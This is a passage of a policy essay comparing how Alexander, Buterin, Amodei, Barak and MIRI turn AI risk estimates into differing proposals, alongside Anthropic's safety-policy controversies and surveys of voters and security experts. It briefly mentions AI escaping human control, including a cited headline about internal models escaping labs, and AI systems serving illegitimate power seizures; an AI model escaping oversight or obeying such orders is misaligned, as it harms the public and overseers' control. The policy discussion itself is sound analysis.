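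Rules that start small and tighten as evidence accumulates suit a danger that develops slowly, because legislatures have time to respond. Amodei proposed such rules in January 2026 even though he expected very powerful AI within a few years, so his proposal depended on governments reacting unusually fast.

### Similar estimates, different programmes

| Person | Estimate | Main policy |
|---|---|---|
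| Alexander | 20% that AI eliminates humanity | A slowdown that the United States and China can verify |
| Buterin | 12% | Faster progress in defensive technology |
| Amodei | 10 to 25% that civilisation collapses | Building frontier AI, with rules on disclosure and testing |
| Barak | No number, but he expects humanity to avoid the worst | Narrow rules and wide access to AI |

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander supports a slowdown in which each country monitors the other's data centres and both limit training to an agreed rate. Researchers could then test each generation of AI thoroughly before developers built the next. He thinks this could add 20 to 50 years, though the world might not need all of them. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because algorithms would eventually improve enough for small groups to race ahead in secret.

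He fears that activists who campaign for a pause will create hostility that makes later cooperation harder, or push governments into a badly designed pause. Such a pause could give the lead to countries that ignored it, or let computing power build up so that progress was very sudden once the pause ended. He also dislikes seeing activists attack alignment researchers and the more careful companies. He still supports more pause activism, "nervously but committedly", provided it doesn't strengthen certain existing groups that he thinks might do more harm than good.

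Buterin calls his programme d/acc, where "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and "acc" for "acceleration". Its defences include air filters and rapid vaccines against engineered diseases, more secure software, and tools that help people recognise false information.

In his essay *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he also favours making people legally liable for harm that AI causes. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI machines would contain a chip that let them run only if three international bodies approved it every week. The approval would apply to all the machines or none, so a government could not switch off its rivals' machines and keep its own running.

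The policies Amodei supports have changed considerably. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), he stressed helping the United States stay ahead in AI that benefits people. In January 2026 he asked for limited rules, mainly on disclosure. That June, his company called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. He signed the July letter from AI company employees, and by September he was saying that "we" need to slow down.

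Barak wants rules that address specific, measurable risks. He argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that broad restrictions can prevent one disaster but make another more likely. Keeping powerful AI from the public might stop a terrorist, but it would leave the best systems to governments and a few companies. He worries about AIs working as officials who would never leak, resign or refuse if a government told them to go after its opponents.

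Amodei's company trains Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Barak thinks this cannot be the main defence, because an AI in a classified setting has too little information to determine what its work is for. He also does not want AI deciding when to leak secrets. He would rather give courts, legislators, journalists and citizens strong AI. An AI inspector could read more secret documents than a human could get through, and the government could then erase its memory of them.

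He would also keep selling advanced models widely and use AI to monitor for misuse. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants an American model's help with a plot. The officer may as well try if the model can only refuse, but trying becomes dangerous if the company might detect the plot.

### Enforcement, rivals and the catastrophe people fear most

These four people disagree partly about whether anyone could enforce a pause. Barak points out that a pause might mean stopping larger training runs, stopping all AI research, or even switching off existing models. Inspectors might struggle to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, and a developer could disguise training a model as running one. He wants more research on verification and would consider a verified pause. But he fears that very intrusive inspections would concentrate power, and that a pause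 would protect today's leading companies from competition.

Alexander and MIRI recognise some of the same weaknesses but draw different conclusions. Alexander accepts that better algorithms would eventually make a complete stop impossible to enforce, and that verification schemes could have flaws nobody has noticed. MIRI would try to prevent better algorithms by controlling research. That might make a halt last longer, but it requires governments to police what scientists study and publish, which someone with Barak's fears would most want to avoid.

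They also make different guesses about China. Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks would produce a well-designed pause if the United States decided it wanted one today. China might agree because it is behind in AI and would benefit from extra time, and because its leaders have expressed concern about the technology. But he has heard from specialists in Washington that China is a poor negotiating partner, and he expects the Trump administration to mishandle the talks. American and Chinese leaders did discuss AI safety in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*, but that is a much smaller step than letting each other inspect data centres.

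Barak hopes both countries can prosper, but he wants the United States and its allies to keep their lead because he thinks a world dominated by China's present government would not be free. Which country leads matters much less to someone who accepts MIRI's argument, because if superintelligence kills everyone, the country that builds it first gains nothing. But if there is an 80% chance that superintelligence goes well, the winner probably gains enormous wealth and military power, and the loser has good reason to be afraid. A high p(doom) therefore makes it easier to argue that rivals have a common interest in stopping.

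The remaining disagreement is about which catastrophe to prevent. Alexander worries less than Barak about a small group seizing power. He thinks a company head who tried it would need too many accomplices, as would a hospital director who wanted doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. He finds a government coup scarier, but thinks even a successful one would probably turn out fine for most people, because a secure dictator in a world of plenty would have little reason to be cruel. Barak would not call a future under a few unelected rulers good, even if everyone were rich.

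This difference can reverse a person's position on a policy without changing their p(doom). Suppose a government is considering letting only two closely supervised companies build advanced AI, which would halve the risk from misaligned AI but increase the risk of a permanent dictatorship by half.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from misaligned AI | 18% | 5% |
| Risk of permanent dictatorship | 2% | 15% |
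| p(doom) now | 20% | 20% |
| p(doom) under the new rule | 9% + 3% = 12% | 2.5% + 22.5% = 25% |

Person A should support the rule and Person B should oppose it, even though they have the same p(doom) and agree about what the rule would do.

### Statements that people with different views signed

The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* recommended no policy, so people with very different estimates of the risk could sign it, whether they wanted to build AI carefully or ban it. David Krueger, the AI researcher who suggested the statement, thought a single sentence could win broader agreement than a long letter. The signers included Amodei, Buterin, Hendrycks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

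Some critics suspected that the companies wanted publicity, or rules that would protect them from competitors. Others thought the statement distracted from harm AI was already doing. The statement did show that concern about extinction was respectable among leading scientists, but it says almost nothing about which policies they would accept.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did public figures from the American left and right. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had signed the 2023 statement, were not among the initial signers.

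People can sign the 2025 statement without expecting doom. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may think that is far too high and want developers to prove that superintelligence is safe before they build it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument supports the same ban, though they would expect it to last much longer. The statement does not explain how to enforce a ban or what to do if another country ignores it, and Alexander, Barak and MIRI disagree on these questions.

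In July 2026 two more letters divided the AI companies. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes one supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and another supporting control over the pace of AI development. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI company that refused to sign the open-weight letter. Open-weight models make AI cheaper and more widely available, but their makers cannot recall them if they prove dangerous.

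More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Nearly half worked for Anthropic, though senior scientists at OpenAI, Google and Meta also signed. The letter asks for the ability to slow down but does not commit anyone to doing so. So people who expect to need a pause and people who only want the option could both support it.

### The conflict over Anthropic

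Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. The company used to promise to pause if it could not provide those safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* calls this the removal of a core safety commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could become less safe. It kept a narrower commitment for periods when it is ahead of its competitors.

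The argument is reasonable for one company, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none of them will pause. An agreement or law that binds all of them would solve the problem, so Anthropic's call in June for the option of a collective slowdown was consistent with its February decision. The laws it supports are a fair test of whether it is sincere.

Critics thought Anthropic failed that test in October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not have required the people who evaluate AI models to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.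 It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development, for example, were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that lawmakers treat a bill a company circulates as what the company is asking for, so a weak draft lowers the starting point for negotiations.

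On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, weakened its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

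The February change is documented, and the October draft gives some support to the charge about lobbying. The accusation of racing is more a dispute about strategy. Amodei has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway and that the world is better off if careful companies are among the leaders. If he is right, a company can fear the technology and still try to build it first without contradicting itself, but his strategy increases the danger it is meant to reduce if rivals respond by moving faster.

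The statement singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as unusually safe. It does not claim that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than those of its competitors.

Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned and said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson saying the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its testing for dangerous abilities and its scaling policy, which sets out when to slow development. This defence was weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because Anthropic had since made its promise to slow down depend partly on its rivals.

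The signers of the November statement united against one company's power but disagree about most other things, including how dangerous AI is and what should replace Anthropic's approach. Soares wants to halt the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open-weight models. Other signers include Thomas Dietterich, who criticized the AI Impacts survey, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had argued against the 2023 extinction statement.

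Other critics think Anthropic has worried too much about catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains that its safety policies have always focused on distant disasters and neglected harms from today's chatbots, such as ordinary errors.

Even within the company, people with the same fear have made opposite choices. Coxon left, while Evan Hubinger agreed with him in public and stayed. Fortune (2026) reports that another employee, Samuel Marks, also wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. A researcher who puts the risk above 10% can decide that nobody should help build the technology, or that as many careful people as possible should work on it.

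### What voters and security professionals want

Both sides claim that the public agrees with them. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and publishes the results to inform policymakers, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), describes which policies voters chose when they had to pick between two at a time.

| Choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Not sure |
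|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have stopped companies from building AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. Most voters preferred it to no regulation, but only about a fifth preferred it to safety standards, so the last row alone could make a ban look like the popular choice.

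The survey's wording probably increased support for the standards. It described them as stopping people from making biological weapons with AI and stopping AI from escaping human control, goals that few people would vote against, while the option without regulation put all responsibility for illegal acts on users. Still, a majority chose more oversight in every question that compared it with less, and Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

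Most voters (82%) also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which is close to the 2025 superintelligence statement. Since 79% did not choose the ban over standards, at least 61% agreed with this condition but did not choose the ban. Those two answers are consistent if these voters want companies to keep improving AI up to human level and then stop until it is safe. The results also suggest that politicians could win support for a ban on superintelligence more easily than for an immediate pause.

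Only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, so Anthropic took a risk by proposing to override state laws in its draft bill. The poll does not show how much voters care about these issues when they choose a candidate, but a few elections offer some evidence.

Companies have spent heavily on those elections. By June, groups affiliated with Public First, which Anthropic supports, had spent $16.6 million on congressional races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A rival group, Leading the Future, made Alex Bores its main target in a New York primary. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He lost narrowly, but Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that his opponent Micah Lasher had co-sponsored the same act and also wanted a moratorium on new data centres. The spending had not made opposing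 AI regulation a winning position. In November, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran a headline saying that the midterm elections favoured candidates who backed regulation.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, asked 111 security professionals how much AI risk is acceptable, a question most surveys leave out. It ran the survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026, and 87% of the respondents had worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 superintelligence statement, sponsored the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped carry it out. The respondents came through professional contacts and recommendations, so they may be more interested in AI risk than their colleagues.

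Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and how high that probability could be before pursuing American leadership in AI became unacceptable. Among the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 16% chose the same range for both, and 39% chose a lower range for the risk.

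The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), combines the first two groups to report that a majority of national security experts see the risk as at or above their tolerance. That overstates the result. The 61% is about 34 of the 111 respondents, because nearly half did not give two definite answers. Someone who estimated a 2% risk and would accept 4% could also count as "at" their limit if both figures fell in the same range. About 25 people clearly saw the risk as above their limit, because their estimate was in a higher range.

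The survey still shows that knowing someone's estimate of the risk is not enough to know what they want. When asked for the highest risk they would accept, 35% of respondents chose a figure below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. Two officials who both put the risk at 5% could therefore disagree about whether to continue.

Most respondents also considered a loss of control much more likely than mass death. The median estimate was a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but most put the risk of human extinction within fifty years below 1%. They apparently expect people to survive most losses of control. This helps explain why they want better testing and clear limits, including human control of nuclear weapons, which 96% supported. They disagreed about whether the United States should focus on winning the race or on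 arms control.

### How well p(doom) predicts policy

A person's p(doom) is a poor guide to the policies they support unless it is very high or very low. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone should accept nearly any sacrifice to prevent it, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, while someone who agrees with LeCun that the chance is below 0.01% has little reason to slow AI down for safety's sake.

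People with very different estimates of the risk can support similar policies. Kokotajlo's p(doom) was at least 70% in 2025. He leads the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2040 Plan A* proposes a pause, with complete openness about research and wide access to AI. Alexander, whose p(doom) is 20%, also wants a verified slowdown. Barak doubts that a pause would be simple or sufficient, but he was pleasantly surprised that the plan tries to spread power instead of concentrating it.

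A person can also change which policy they support while their estimate of the risk stays about the same. Amodei gave his 2025 and June 2026 estimates in response to different questions, but they show no sign of a large increase. Over the same period he went from stressing American leadership to asking for a slowdown. He probably changed his mind more about how fast AI was improving, or what governments might agree to, than about the final risk.

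Surveys of specialists also suggest that a person's p(doom) is a poor guide to the policies they support. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample wanted AGI to come later, a preference that makes as much sense with a p(doom) of 10% as with one of 90%. Guests at the 2026 summit most wanted more work on AI-enabled seizures of power, which no one could have predicted from their median p(doom).

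These comparisons are weak evidence because they cover only four famous people, two of whom (Amodei and Barak) work for AI companies and two of whom (Alexander and Buterin) have public reputations to consider. A proper test would involve asking many people for their p(doom), the causes they fear and the policies they support, then measuring how much each answer helps to predict the others. The Institute for Security and Technology has already collected risk estimates, limits and policy preferences from the same 111 people, and it has invited other researchers to analyse the data.
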